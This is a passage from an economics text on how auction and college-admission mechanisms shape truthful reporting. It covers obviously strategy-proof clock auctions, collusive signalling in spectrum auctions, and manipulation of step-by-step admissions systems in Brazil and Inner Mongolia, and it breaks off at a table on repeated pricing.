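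VCG payments would remove the simplest reason for bidders to understate their values. But the proxies would then also have to find out how much value the market could produce without each bidder, which would use up some of the exchanges they save. And if the auction stopped at an allocation worth 75% of the maximum value, bidders who could steer it towards a better one would have far more to gain than in the auctions of Brero and Soumalias.

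## Auctions in which prices rise round by round

Bidders who can't put a figure on an item may still know whether they want it at a given price. An auctioneer who raises prices in rounds asks only "do you still want it at this price?", and stops when bidders want no more than there is to sell. For a single item, bidders answer this question more honestly than a request for a sealed bid. When several items are for sale and everyone can see the bids, this format also lets rivals divide the items among themselves while prices are still low.

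### Why a rising price is easier to answer

In theory, choosing when to leave a rising auction for one item is the same decision as choosing a bid in a sealed second-price auction. In both, the bidder picks a maximum, and the best maximum is what the item is worth to them. Yet laboratory subjects choose that maximum much more often in the rising auction. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) explains the difference with a stricter kind of dominance. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at the first point where it departs from any alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best possible result. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if every participant has such a strategy.

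Suppose the item is worth $10 to a bidder and the price has reached $6. If she quits now, she gains nothing. If she stays and plans to quit at $10, the worst she can do is also gain nothing, so staying can't be a mistake whatever her rivals do. Once the price is above $10, staying can't earn her a profit, and she loses money if she wins.

Suppose a bidder who values an item at $10 must choose between sealed bids of $10 and $11 in a second-price auction. The higher bid can look attractive because $11 might win at a price of $2, while $10 might lose. To see that $11 is no better, the bidder has to consider the rivals' possible bids and notice that whenever $11 would win at $2, $10 would too. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person who can't reason case by case like this would still recognise it as dominant.

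A rising price also requires less trust. A bidder who submits a sealed bid of $10 relies on the auctioneer not to invent a rival bid of $9.99. When the price rises round by round, the auctioneer can still pretend that a rival is in, but the bidder does best to stay until $10 anyway, since leaving earlier brings nothing. Li's second theorem generalises this point by showing that the obviously strategy-proof rules are the ones an organiser can carry out even if it can only make promises to each respondent that the respondent could catch it breaking.

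### Li's experiments

Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten second-price auctions with sealed bids, and the other half played ten with a rising price clock. Each subject knew what the prize was worth to them, and the values within a group were never more than $20 apart. All the groups then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount between $0 and $3 and paid the second-highest bid plus that amount. Li added the variant to check whether subjects did better in the clock auctions only because they had met such auctions before.

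Finally, the groups played a game with no bidding. Four cash prizes, worth between $0 and $1.25, went to the four subjects in order of a random priority score. In the sealed version, everyone ranked the prizes at the same time, and a computer went down the priority order, giving each person the prize they had ranked highest among those left. In the step-by-step version, subjects took turns picking from the remaining prizes. Everyone does best by choosing larger prizes over smaller ones, so any mistake is easy to spot.

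| Game | Measure of error | Sealed | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction, rounds 1–5 | Average gap between actual and correct price | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Ordinary auction, rounds 6–10 | Same | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar variant, rounds 1–5 | Same, before the random amount | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar variant, rounds 6–10 | Same, before the random amount | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prize game, rounds 1–5 | Games with a wrong result | 43.3% | 7.8% |
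| Prize game, rounds 6–10 | Same | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The auction errors were large relative to the stakes. If everyone had bid their value, the winner would have made about $4 on average, and the typical sealed-bid error in the early rounds was twice that. In the prize game, 29% of the lists were out of order, and the most common mistake was to put the second-best prize first. Ranking honestly isn't obviously dominant here, because it might yield only the third-best prize, while putting the second-best prize first might win that prize.

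Small stakes don't explain the mistakes. Li later ran the prize game once with 404 new subjects and prizes twelve times as large. The result was wrong in 40% of the sealed games and 8% of the step-by-step ones. Subjects who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average.

The cause of the improvement is less certain. Experimenters who repeated Li's auctions added formats between the sealed bid and the clock to separate three changes: watching a clock run after bidding, answering on the clock, and hearing when rivals drop out. Watching the clock and hearing about exits each brought bids significantly closer to bidders' values. Answering on the clock, which makes honesty obviously dominant, had no significant effect. The clock may therefore help in auctions mainly by showing people how their bid relates to the price. The prize game had no clock, so this doesn't explain the gap there.

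Obvious strategy-proofness is also hard to achieve when a mechanism must decide more than who gets a single unit. For single-unit decisions, Li proved that every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a clock auction, possibly with a different clock for each person. *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li 2019) corrects a corner case. When bidders want several different items, there may be no obviously strategy-proof way to find the best allocation. If the items are substitutes and bidders' values are independent, an obviously strategy-proof mechanism can still secure at least half of the best expected value. Governments that sell many radio licences at once have usually wanted more than half, so they have raised the prices of all the licences together and accepted that bidders may do better by bidding dishonestly.

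### Two bidders who stop at one licence each

Suppose two identical licences are for sale at the same rising price. Bidders A and B each say how many licences they still want. They can see each other's answers, and neither can increase their number after reducing it. Each bidder has a private value that is the same for both licences and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. B's value is 80.

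Suppose A cuts its demand to one licence while the price is still near 0. If B does the same, the auction ends and B gains 80. If B holds out for both, the auction continues until the price reaches A's value, v. B then gains 2 × (80 − v) if v is below 80, and nothing otherwise. B's average gain over all possible values of v is 80²/100 = 64, so B does better to settle for one. Holding out for a while before settling doesn't help either.

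A can work this out in advance and see that cutting demand is safe, and B can reason the same way about A. Both therefore drop to one licence immediately, and the seller gets nothing. If A's value was 30, the licences are worth 110 in total, compared with 160 if B had won both.

Economists call this *demand reduction*. B answers falsely when it refuses a second licence at a price near 0, since the licence is worth 80 to B. B gains from this because asking for the second licence would raise the price of the first. A bidder for a single item lacks this incentive because it is buying nothing else whose price could rise.

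In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) use this setting to compare rising prices with sealed bids. If the two bidders submit sealed bids and pay the third-highest bid, there is one equilibrium in which both bid their true values and another in which both ask for only one licence. If prices rise instead and the bidders can see each other's demand, the only equilibrium is the one in which both ask for one licence. This result assumes that the bidders rule out dominated strategies and infer only that a rival who stays in has a value above the current price.

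### Bids that named a market

Real bidders usually want different things, so they also have to agree on who gets what. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold 1,479 mobile-phone licences between August 1996 and January 1997, three in each of 493 local markets. After every round it published every bid and the bidder's name. Bids were in whole dollars and often ran to hundreds of thousands or millions, so changing the last three digits cost almost nothing. Those digits were enough to give the number of any market.

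The telephone company US West and a smaller rival, McLeod, both wanted a licence in Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). McLeod also held the high bids on several licences in Iowa, including Waterloo and Marshalltown, where US West had shown no interest.

| Round | Rochester | Waterloo | Marshalltown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod $287,000 | McLeod $56,000 |
| 58 | McLeod $795,000 | | |
| 59 | US West $875,000 | US West $313,378 | |
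| 60 | | McLeod $345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod $963,000 | | |
| 64 | US West $1,059,000 | | US West $62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod $69,000 |

McLeod had to pay more to win back each Iowa licence, and it could tell why from the "378" in US West's bids. It stopped bidding in Rochester after round 62, and US West won there. Klemperer (2002) points out in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* that the punishment cost US West nothing, because McLeod outbid it both times. But US West risked winning licences it didn't want if McLeod hadn't outbid it.

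Bidders could send the same message without a code. NorthCoast and NextWave were competing for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast suddenly bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had held the high bid for more than a hundred rounds. NextWave paid $1,473,000 to get Harrisburg back and gave up on Canton. (NorthCoast ended many of its bids with "011", so the digits were only a signature.)

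Cramton and Schwartz searched the auction's 23,157 bids for this pattern and confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation, relying partly on judgement. Bidders used codes in 23 bouts and got the licence they wanted in 12 of them. In the 14 bouts without codes, they got it in 7, almost the same rate. Cramton and Schwartz stress that the evidence is circumstantial. Their search would also have missed threats that worked immediately.

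### What the messages did to prices

Cramton and Schwartz estimated what licences would have sold for without signalling, using population, income, earlier auction prices and the number of early bidders in each market. Licences that bidders won after successful retaliation sold for $12 million to $18 million less than predicted, a small amount in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. Retaliation also raised some prices, by about $5.5 million in total, because the victims had to buy back their own licences.

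Cramton and Schwartz think these figures miss most of the effect. Bidders retaliate only where a rival is still fighting, which tends to be where prices are high. If the threat alone keeps a rival away, the licence sells cheaply without any suspicious bids.

They therefore compared bidders instead of licences. Six companies signalled regularly and together won about 40% of the spectrum. On the two blocks of licences open to everyone, they paid $2.52 for each person living in the area covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. Part of this gap comes from Sprint, which paid unusually high prices. Without Sprint, the other bidders' average falls to $3.58. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, the estimated prices are $3.06 for signallers and $4.41 for the rest, a 31% discount. The paper reports 36% because it divides the gap by the midpoint of the two prices. On the third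 block, which the FCC reserved for smaller companies and where competition was stronger, the raw averages were almost equal, at $1.67 and $1.65.

A 31% discount on so much spectrum would be a serious loss to the seller, but the comparison can't show that signalling caused it. The six companies are a small group and may have been better than their rivals at spotting neglected markets. The near-equal prices on the reserved block fit the signalling explanation, since threats should matter less where a third bidder is ready to step in, but they would also fit if skilled bidders find bargains only where competition is weak.

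### An auction that ended after two rounds

In October 1999, Germany offered ten blocks of mobile-phone spectrum to its four existing operators. Any new bid on a block had to be at least 10% higher than the last. Mannesmann opened by bidding 36.36 million marks for each of blocks 1 to 5, 40 million for each of blocks 6 to 9, and 56 million for block 10, which was 40% larger. T-Mobil responded by bidding 40.01 million for each of blocks 1 to 5 and did not bid on the others. Nobody bid in the third round, so the two companies got five blocks each, and the government collected 416 million marks.

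The odd figure of 36.36 million makes sense because adding the 10% brings it to almost exactly 40 million. Mannesmann had in effect named a price for all ten blocks and shown which half it was leaving for T-Mobil. According to Klemperer, one of T-Mobil's managers said there had been no agreement but that T-Mobil "interpreted Mannesman's first bid as an offer".

Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter (2001), in *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions*, argue that the result did not require collusion, even tacit collusion. They had advised one of the bidders before the auction. In their account, the two large companies were short of spectrum, while the two smaller ones had plenty, and Mannesmann's opening bid was just high enough to make the smaller ones leave. Only the large companies then remained, and they had a good idea of what the blocks were worth to both of them.

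Suppose A and B are bidding for four blocks, and each values a first block at 10, a second at 8, a third at 4 and a fourth at 2. If both answer honestly as a single price rises from zero, each cuts its demand to two blocks when the price reaches 4, pays 8 for blocks worth 18, and gains 10. If both ask for only two blocks at the start, the auction ends at a price of zero and each gains 18.

B will end up with two blocks anyway, so it should take them while they are cheap. It can't credibly threaten to demand three blocks and keep raising the price until A settles for one, because A wouldn't give up its second block until the price reached 8, and a third block is worth only 4 to B.

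The auction's *activity rule* strengthens this reasoning. Bidders who reduced the number of blocks they were bidding for could never increase it again. Auctioneers use such rules to stop bidders from hiding their intentions until the end. Here, the rule also meant that once A had come down to two blocks, B could be sure of ending the auction by doing the same. Grimm and colleagues prove that when small mistakes are possible and the price rises in small enough steps, the only equilibrium in such an auction is an equal split at the lowest price.

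Their proof assumes that both bidders know each other's values exactly. Without that assumption, the outcome can be very different, as Germany's next sale shows. In 2000, seven companies competed for twelve blocks of spectrum for the next generation of phones, and a licence required at least two blocks. When one company left, the other six could have ended the auction by asking for two blocks each, but they all kept asking for three. The price of a two-block licence rose from about €5 billion to more than €8 billion before all six settled for two blocks. Ewerhart and Moldovanu's *A Stylized Model of the German UMTS Auction* shows that continuing to bid in this way can also be an equilibrium. Bidders in the model are unsure of one another's values and care how many competitors will remain in the phone market, so it can be worth paying more to find out whether another rival will quit.

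### A clock followed by sealed bids

Demand reduction pays because asking for more raises the price of what the bidder would have won anyway. VCG payments, which charge each winner for the loss they cause the others, break this link. The *combinatorial clock auction*, which Lawrence Ausubel, Peter Cramton and Paul Milgrom proposed in 2006 and Canada used for its 2014 sale, combines them with rising prices:

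1. In the clock phase, the auctioneer announces a price for each item, and each bidder names the package they would buy. Prices rise for items that too many bidders want.
2. When no item has too many takers, each bidder submits sealed bids for as many packages as they like.
3. A computer considers all the bids from both phases, finds the allocation with the highest total, and charges VCG payments or something close to them.

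An activity rule connects the clock phase to the sealed-bid phase. Without one, bidders could name any package during the clock phase and reveal what they wanted only in their sealed bids. A typical rule applies when a bidder switches from a large package to a small one while the large one costs d more. The bidder's later bid for the large package can't exceed their bid for the small one by more than d.

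Levin and Skrzypacz describe the format as essentially a Vickrey auction in rounds. In the four-block example, this removes demand reduction, though other problems can arise. If A and B are honest, each gets two blocks. A pays 4 + 2 = 6, which is what B would have gained from A's two blocks, and B pays 6 for the same reason. Each gains 12, and asking for fewer blocks would not lower the price of the ones they keep.

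Now suppose B keeps asking for all four blocks until the price reaches 7, then cuts its demand to two. A bids honestly and has been asking for two since the price passed 4, so the clock stops. B gave up two blocks when they cost 14 together, so the activity rule lets B bid up to 14 more for four blocks than for two. If B bids 18 for two blocks and 32 for four, the computer still gives each bidder two, because 18 + 18 is more than 32. B still pays 6, but A now pays 32 − 18 = 14, so A's gain falls from 12 to 4.

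The exaggeration has to start early. If B had bid honestly in the clock rounds, it would have given up its fourth block at a price of 2 and its third at 4, and the activity rule would have limited the extra bid to 6. The rule prevents bidders from waiting until the sealed phase to start exaggerating, but it gives those who want to exaggerate then a reason to overstate demand from the first rounds.

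B gains no money from this, so its motive must come from outside the auction. Phone companies compete for customers after the sale, and a rival that has overpaid has less to spend on its network. B also risks a smaller gain if it has misjudged A. Suppose A's first two blocks were worth only 5 each and the other two 1 each. A would leave once the price passed 5, and B, still asking for four blocks, would have to take them all. It would pay 12 for blocks worth 24, a gain of 12. If it had bid honestly, it would have won two blocks for 2 and gained 16.

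The risk disappears once the clock stops, because A has shown that it will pay at least 14 for its two blocks. B's extra 14 can't win them and affects only A's bill. Levin and Skrzypacz found that the format has many ex post equilibria because it has bidders submit numbers that can't change their own result. In some equilibria bidders exaggerate their demand, in others they understate it, and in others they drive up a rival's costs.

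If bidders care only about their own results, honesty is one of these equilibria, but it depends on how they break ties. If they choose between equally good answers by picking the one that costs their rivals more, no equilibrium can both produce the best allocation and reveal everyone's values in the clock phase, because rivals would use what a strong bidder revealed there to raise its payment in the sealed phase. This is a ratchet effect within a single auction, except that rivals, not the questioner, exploit what the bidder revealed. It also undermines the purpose of the clock phase, which is to help bidders learn about demand before they commit.

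### What sellers can hide or forbid

After the coded bids, the FCC replaced typed amounts with a "click box" of nine fixed increments, and a bid could rise by at most 90% in a round. This makes codes in the final digits impossible, and honest bidders lose little except the ability to jump quickly to the price they expect. But the 14 bouts without codes suggest that retaliation works about as well without them. AT&T used a code once, early in the auction, and then retaliated three more times without one. Fixed increments also wouldn't have stopped Mannesmann from making its offer, since a bid one step lower on five blocks than on the other five would have been just as clear.

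Hiding the bidders' names would have done more to hinder US West, which could punish McLeod only if it knew where McLeod was the high bidder. Cramton and Schwartz (2000) argue in *Collusive Bidding* that publishing bids in full let bidders tell rivals which licences to avoid. Secrecy is less effective when there are few bidders. The German auctioneer published only the highest bid on each block, but T-Mobil knew who had made the offer because it had only one serious rival.

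Secrecy also takes away information that honest bidders use. When nobody is sure what a licence is worth, the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated it most, so bidders are somewhat reassured when they see well-informed rivals stay in. Bidders who can't tell an expert from a speculator have reason to bid more cautiously. If the auctioneer hides the number of active bidders as well as their names, bidders also can't see when rivals drop out, which is the information that brought laboratory bids closer to true values.

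Activity rules speed up the auction, make early bids more informative, and limit how much a bidder can raise its demand again to punish a rival. A drawback of Germany's rule was that it made reductions in demand irreversible, and therefore believable as offers to share. Relaxing the rule would make such offers less credible, but would let bidders hold back until the last rounds.

More bidders and a higher starting price discourage every kind of sharing because they reduce what rivals can gain from it, and neither requires the seller to hide anything. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that the FCC could have given small companies the same help on the two open blocks as on the reserved one. Klemperer emphasises the *reserve price*, the lowest price at which the seller will sell. In 2000, Switzerland had nine likely bidders for four phone licences, but it let them form joint bids in the last week.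 That left four bidders, each allowed to buy only one licence, so the licences sold at the reserve price, a thirtieth of what Britain and Germany had raised per person. A high reserve would have protected the government even with four bidders, but it might have left a licence unsold, which officials tend to find more embarrassing than a low price.

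## College admissions that let applicants revise their choices

Universities with more applicants than places usually choose by exam score. The lowest score that gets an applicant in is the *cutoff*, and it works much like a price, because it rises until demand matches the number of places. Some admissions offices publish provisional cutoffs and let applicants change their choices in response, as bidders do when an auctioneer announces a new price. But unlike a winning bidder, who has to pay, an applicant may be able to hold a place for a few days and give it up at the last minute. Applicants with high scores can use such temporary choices to drive others away.

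### Deferred acceptance from a list

The standard procedure in economic theory is *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each applicant submits a ranked list of colleges, and a computer does the rest:

1. It enters each applicant at the first college on their list. Each college provisionally holds its highest-ranked applicants, up to its number of places, and rejects the others.
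2. It enters each rejected applicant at the next college on their list. Each college compares the newcomers with the applicants it already holds, and again keeps the best.
3. It repeats step 2 until there are no new rejections or the rejected applicants have no colleges left to try. Only then do the acceptances become final.

The resulting match is *stable*, which means that no applicant prefers another college to their own if that college has an empty place or has admitted someone it ranks below them. Ranking colleges honestly is a dominant strategy. An applicant loses nothing by trying an ambitious college first, because if it rejects them, the next college on their list will still drop a weaker applicant to make room.

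Many applicants don't trust that it is safe to list colleges likely to reject them, so they leave those colleges out. *The iterative deferred acceptance mechanism* (Bó and Hakimov, 2022) proposes a version of deferred acceptance that asks applicants for one choice at a time. After each round, the admissions office publishes each college's cutoff score, and rejected applicants choose again among the colleges where their score is high enough. Applicants who have been tentatively accepted can't switch colleges. Cutoffs can therefore only rise, so an applicant whose score is too low for a college won't qualify for it in a later round.

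### Three applicants and three colleges

Suppose colleges P, Q and R have one place each. They rank applicants differently, perhaps because one gives more weight to mathematics and another to languages.

| Applicant | Order of preference | College | Ranking of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | P, R, Q | P | Clara, Ana, Bruno |
| Bruno | P, Q, R | Q | Bruno, Clara, Ana |
| Clara | Q, P, R | R | Clara, Bruno, Ana |

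If everyone chooses the best college still open to them, the procedure takes four rounds:

- In round 1, Ana and Bruno choose P, and Clara chooses Q. P rejects Bruno.
- In round 2, Bruno chooses Q, which drops Clara.
- In round 3, Clara chooses P, which drops Ana.
- In round 4, Ana chooses R.

Ana can't do better if the others play this way. If she starts with R, she stays there. If she starts with Q, she loses to Clara and moves to P in round 2. Bruno then takes Q from Clara, Clara takes P from Ana, and Ana still ends up at R. Bruno can't get P, because Ana outranks him there, and Clara can't get Q, because Bruno goes there as soon as P rejects him.

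Bó and Hakimov prove that under these rules it is always an ex post equilibrium for applicants to choose the best college open to them, provided that they can make as many choices as they need. As in other mechanisms that collect sealed reports in steps, applicants who lie along the way can achieve nothing that they couldn't with a single false list.

The strategy isn't dominant, because other applicants may react to when they are rejected. Suppose Bruno goes to Q if P rejects him in round 1, but to R if P rejects him in round 2. Ana should then waste her first choice on Q and take P in round 2. Bruno then goes to R, so Clara stays at Q and Ana keeps P. Like the "crazy" bidding plans described earlier, Bruno's plan leaves him worse off.

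### Brazil and Inner Mongolia

Brazil assigns places at public universities through a national platform called SISU. According to Bó and Hakimov, more than two million people a year use it, and the January 2016 round offered more than 228,000 places. The rules changed several times between 2010 and 2016. Under the 2010 rules, applicants chose one course on each of four days, and SISU published every course's cutoff after each day. They could change their choice every day, whether or not their score was above the cutoff, and only the last day's choice counted.

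The Chinese region of Inner Mongolia introduced a faster system in 2006, and more than 200,000 students a year came to use it. *Time-constrained Dynamic Mechanisms for College Admissions* (Chen, Pereyra and Zhu, 2025) describes how it worked for the top tier of universities in 2018. Applicants chose one university and up to six programmes within it, and could revise their choice during a session of about eleven hours. They could see their rank at that university in real time, and every hour the system published all the cutoffs and applicants.

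Inner Mongolia closed the session in stages. Applicants with the highest scores had to finish first, and each lower band of 30 points had one more hour than the band above it. Chen and colleagues quote a 2022 press report about an applicant to Beijing Normal University, which had ten places for the region. In the last minutes, her rank kept moving between tenth and eleventh. Her mother urged her to switch, but she stayed and got in.

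### Waiting until others have no time to respond

Both systems let applicants change their choice while a college was holding them, and both stopped at a fixed time. These rules give applicants two new ways to gain at others' expense, one of which is to wait.

If Ana, Bruno and Clara use the four-day version of SISU and always choose the best open college, Ana again ends up at R on the fourth day. But suppose she chooses R for the first two days and switches to P on the third. Bruno loses P that evening and moves to Q on the fourth day. Clara then loses Q. P ranks her first, so she would have displaced Ana there, but she has no day left to move. Ana keeps P, and Clara gets no place.

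A chain of rejections can return to the applicant who started it only if colleges rank applicants differently. In Inner Mongolia, all colleges used the same exam score, so each rejected applicant could displace only someone with a lower score, and the chain could never get back to the first applicant.

### Raising a cutoff for an accomplice

The other method works even if all colleges use the same score. In Bó and Hakimov's example, four applicants compete for three colleges, P, Q and R, with one place each. Dora has 400 points, Enzo 300, Flávia 200 and Gil 100. Dora likes Q best, while the others prefer P, then Q, then R. If everyone is honest, Dora gets Q, Enzo gets P, Flávia gets R, and Gil gets nothing.

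Now suppose Dora agrees to help Gil. She chooses P for three days while Gil waits at R, and on the last day she moves to Q and Gil moves to P.

| Day | P: leader and cutoff | Q: leader and cutoff | R: leader and cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dora, 400 | nobody, 0 | Gil, 100 |
| 2 | Dora, 400 | Enzo, 300 | Gil, 100 |
| 3 | Dora, 400 | Enzo, 300 | Flávia, 200 |
| 4 | Gil, 100 | Dora, 400 | Flávia, 200 |

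Enzo and Flávia both want P, but its cutoff of 400 deters them. When Dora switches from P to Q on the last day, only Gil knows that her place at P is free. Dora gets Q, as she would have anyway. Gil, who has the lowest score, gets P, everyone else's favourite, while Enzo, who has the second-highest score, gets no place. Even if Enzo had guessed the plan and returned to P on the last day, Dora would still have got Q, and Gil would have been no worse off than under honest play.

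Dora's false choices are a form of signalling, but she means them to mislead those who see them. Publishing interim results in a vote also tempts people to mislead others, but unlike Dora, a voter in the Borda procedure described earlier could not take an answer back.

A group that wants to control a cutoff needs about as many high scorers as there are places. That number can be low even at a large university, because applicants apply to particular courses, which are often small. Brazil's federal universities also divide the places on each course into five groups, reserved for applicants with different ethnic and income characteristics. In January 2016, the median number of places per option was only five. Chinese universities similarly set a separate quota for each province on each programme.

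Bó and Hakimov quote a 2014 China News report on suspicious behaviour in Inner Mongolia. Officials there noticed high scorers choosing colleges with low cutoffs, and weaker applicants, often from the same school, choosing colleges beyond their reach. The rankings then changed two or three minutes before the deadline, and the officials concluded that schools were organising their best students to hold places for others. For Brazil, Bó and Hakimov found only an online video explaining how to hold places this way. Neither source shows how common the practice was.

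Closing in stages gives some protection. If Dora is in a higher band than Gil, she has to leave P before his band closes, and everyone else in his band then has an hour to notice the free place. The trick can still work between applicants in the same band, which may include thousands of people.

### What applicants did in the last hours

Brazilian applicants could not rely on the provisional cutoffs. Bó and Hakimov report that in 2016 the cutoffs of many courses rose or fell substantially from one day to the next. An applicant who went by the current cutoff might therefore avoid a course that would have admitted them or choose one that would reject them.

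Chen and colleagues used the hourly lists from Inner Mongolia in 2018 to follow applicants to the top tier of universities.

| | Science and technology | Social science and humanities |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 21,107 | 6,089 |
| Changed their choice in the final round | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Changed in the final round and still got no place | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| Got no place, but scored at least the final cutoff of a university they had chosen earlier | 5.5% | 5.3% |

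The applicants in the last row are the most troubling case, because they would have got a place if they had gone back to an earlier choice. They make up about half of the science applicants without a place and nearly a third of the humanities applicants without one, although they could still apply to lower-tier universities.

Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to lack of time. In one of their theoretical examples, four applicants with random preferences compete for four places, and the procedure stops after two rounds. The lowest-scoring applicant then gets no place 29% of the time, whereas everyone gets one under ordinary deferred acceptance.

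Lack of time can't fully explain the last row, however. If applicants had always chosen the best open university and stayed there until it rejected them, cutoffs could only have risen, and nobody would have ended up with a score above the final cutoff of a university that had rejected them. So either some cutoffs fell, or some applicants gave up places they could have kept. Enzo would appear in this row, since he chose P on the first day and its final cutoff was far below his score, but so would an honest applicant who gave up a safe place to try for a better one and didn't get it.

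Chen and colleagues argue that applicants were unlikely to wait deliberately. The common exam score removed the advantage Ana had, applicants had to make a first choice within two hours, and each change required a code sent by phone. In their 2022 survey, more than 85% of respondents said they applied to the best university that would admit them. These arguments apply mainly to individuals acting alone. A group raising a cutoff would also make its first choices early and switch at the end, and such a switch would look the same as an honest change of mind in hourly data.

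### Laboratory comparisons

In theory, asking for one choice at a time should make people less truthful, because honesty is then an equilibrium strategy but not a dominant one. Two experiments compared ordinary deferred acceptance with step-by-step versions in which applicants could not leave a college that was holding their application.

Bó and Hakimov (2020), in *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance*, recruited 288 students in Berlin. Groups of eight competed for eight universities with one place each, over 20 rounds, with new preferences and grades each round. Students knew everyone's preferences but only their own grades. Admission to a first choice paid €22, and each lower choice paid €3 less. A third of the students submitted lists, a third chose one university at a time, and a third did the same but also saw the cutoffs.

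*Static versus dynamic deferred acceptance in school choice* (Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz, 2019) reports an experiment with 192 students in Valencia, 96 of whom took part in the comparison relevant here. Students competed in groups of four for four schools with one place each. They played four different problems six times each, and knew everyone's preferences and how each school ranked the students.

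| Experiment and procedure | Truthful play | Stable matches |
|---|---|---|
| Bó and Hakimov: full list | 48% | 37% |
| Bó and Hakimov: one choice at a time, no cutoffs | 64% | 60% |
| Bó and Hakimov: one choice at a time, with cutoffs | 70% | 65% |
| Klijn and colleagues: full list | 47% | 64% |
| Klijn and colleagues: one choice at a time, no cutoffs | 55% | 77% |

In the Berlin experiment, both step-by-step versions did significantly better than lists on both measures. Showing cutoffs had a smaller effect, which was significant only for truthful play in the last ten rounds. In those rounds, 82% of subjects who saw cutoffs were truthful, compared with 74% of those who chose step by step without them and 55% of those who submitted lists.

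The most common mistake under every procedure was to skip a university that seemed too popular or too demanding. Bó and Hakimov think the step-by-step versions helped because subjects who skipped their favourite to be safe, and were then rejected by the "safe" choice, immediately had a reason to doubt the strategy. Obvious strategy-proofness can't explain the improvement, since in general no procedure that always produces a stable match has that property.

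The evidence for an improvement was weaker in Valencia, where the share of stable matches was significantly higher in only one of the four problems. The difference in truthful play was also partly due to how Klijn and colleagues measured it. A subject who submits a list reveals a complete ranking, while a subject who gets a place in the first round reveals only one choice and so has fewer chances to be counted as untruthful. When Klijn and colleagues checked each list only down to the school that the subject would get in the best stable match, the rates of truthful play for lists were 51%, 62%, 64% and 55% in the four problems. The step-by-step rates were 52%, 63%, 63% and 43%, so the advantage disappeared. Bó and Hakimov still found a difference after making a similar correction.

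Bó and Hakimov suggest two reasons for the different results. Their markets had twice as many universities, which makes a full list harder to write and gives subjects more rejections to learn from. Their subjects also didn't know one another's grades, so they had to guess which universities would admit them. Subjects in Valencia could in principle work this out from the start.

The share of truthful lists was almost the same in both experiments, at 48% and 47%, so the larger market can't have mattered simply by making lists less honest. But the experiments differed in how often those lists led to a stable match. Three of the four problems in Valencia had more than one stable match, so a group could misreport and still reach one, whereas nearly all the Berlin markets had only one. Neither experiment varied size, information and the number of stable matches separately, so their effects are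 hard to tell apart. Real admissions are closer to the Berlin design, with many options and uncertainty about rivals' scores.

Both experiments made choices binding, so they provide little evidence about systems like SISU. *A Dynamic Matching Mechanism for College Admissions* (Gong and Liang, 2025) tested a system like Inner Mongolia's, in which applicants can revise freely. In a simple setting, it produced fewer stable matches than deferred acceptance, as predicted. In a complex setting, the two did equally well, because deferred acceptance did worse than it had in the simple one.

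### Making choices binding

Bó and Hakimov's main remedy is to make applicants keep a choice for as long as the college would admit them. They compare this to the activity rules in auctions. Under this rule, Dora could not pretend to want P, because she would be stuck there. Ana would gain nothing by waiting, because the procedure would continue until Clara had responded.

Binding choices make early mistakes more harmful. In the Berlin treatment with cutoffs, some subjects made an untruthful first choice and kept that place to the end. Of these, 59% missed out on a university they preferred, even though it had admitted someone with a lower grade, compared with 27% of those who got their place in a later round. The procedure can also need as many rounds as there are applicants, which happens if all applicants have the same preferences and each college has one place.

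Bó and Hakimov therefore suggest running a fixed number of rounds, then asking applicants to rank their remaining options and finishing with ordinary deferred acceptance. Chen and colleagues object that this would make the process less transparent, and transparency was the main reason officials gave for the real-time system. Before that system was introduced, parents had pressed officials for information about the match, and some had used personal connections to get it.

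Inner Mongolia has since switched to ranked lists. Under the 2025 plan from the region's education department, 内蒙古自治区教育厅 (2025), most applicants rank up to 45 options, each a group of programmes at one university. A computer goes through the applicants in order of score and gives each one the first option on their list that still has room. When every college uses the same score, this produces the same result as deferred acceptance, apart from the limit of 45 and the later division into programmes. Applicants no longer see provisional cutoffs that a classmate could manipulate, but they must choose which options to list before they know where anyone else is applying.

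## A seller who quotes the same buyer a price again and again

A seller, unlike an admissions office, can make money from knowing how much someone would give up for what it offers. If the seller expects to meet the same buyer again, it can use the buyer's answer to one price to set the next, so the buyer has a reason to reject a price they would otherwise accept. This is the simplest form of the ratchet effect, with only one respondent.

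### Two periods and two kinds of buyer

Suppose a seller with no costs offers a buyer a service in each of two periods. The service is worth either 10 or 4 per period to the buyer, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. Both value second-period money at d times its face value. The *discount factor* d is 1 for someone who is perfectly patient and 0 for someone who cares only about the first period.

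With only one period, the seller would charge 10. It would sell half the time and earn 5 on average, while a price of 4 would always sell but earn only 4.

With two periods and no binding promise about the second price, the seller will set that price using what the first answer reveals. If only a high-value buyer would buy at the first price, the seller will charge 10 after a purchase and 4 after a refusal. A high-value buyer therefore gains 10 − p by buying at a first price of p, and nothing in the second period. Refusing lets the buyer gain 6 in the second period, which is worth 6d today, so the buyer accepts only if p is at most 10 − 6d.

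At d = 0.5 the limit is 7, so the seller has to cut the price by 3 to get an honest answer. At d = 1 the limit is 4, a price that a low-value buyer also accepts, so the seller learns nothing from the sale.

Charging 10 in the first period doesn't avoid this problem. If high-value buyers always bought at 10, the seller would charge 4 after a refusal, so high-value buyers would refuse. At most a third of them buy. A buyer who refuses then has a 40% chance of having the high value, which is just enough for the seller to be willing to keep charging 10. At d = 0.5, the seller earns only about 4.17 this way.

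| Seller's plan | First price | Second price | Average revenue | At d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
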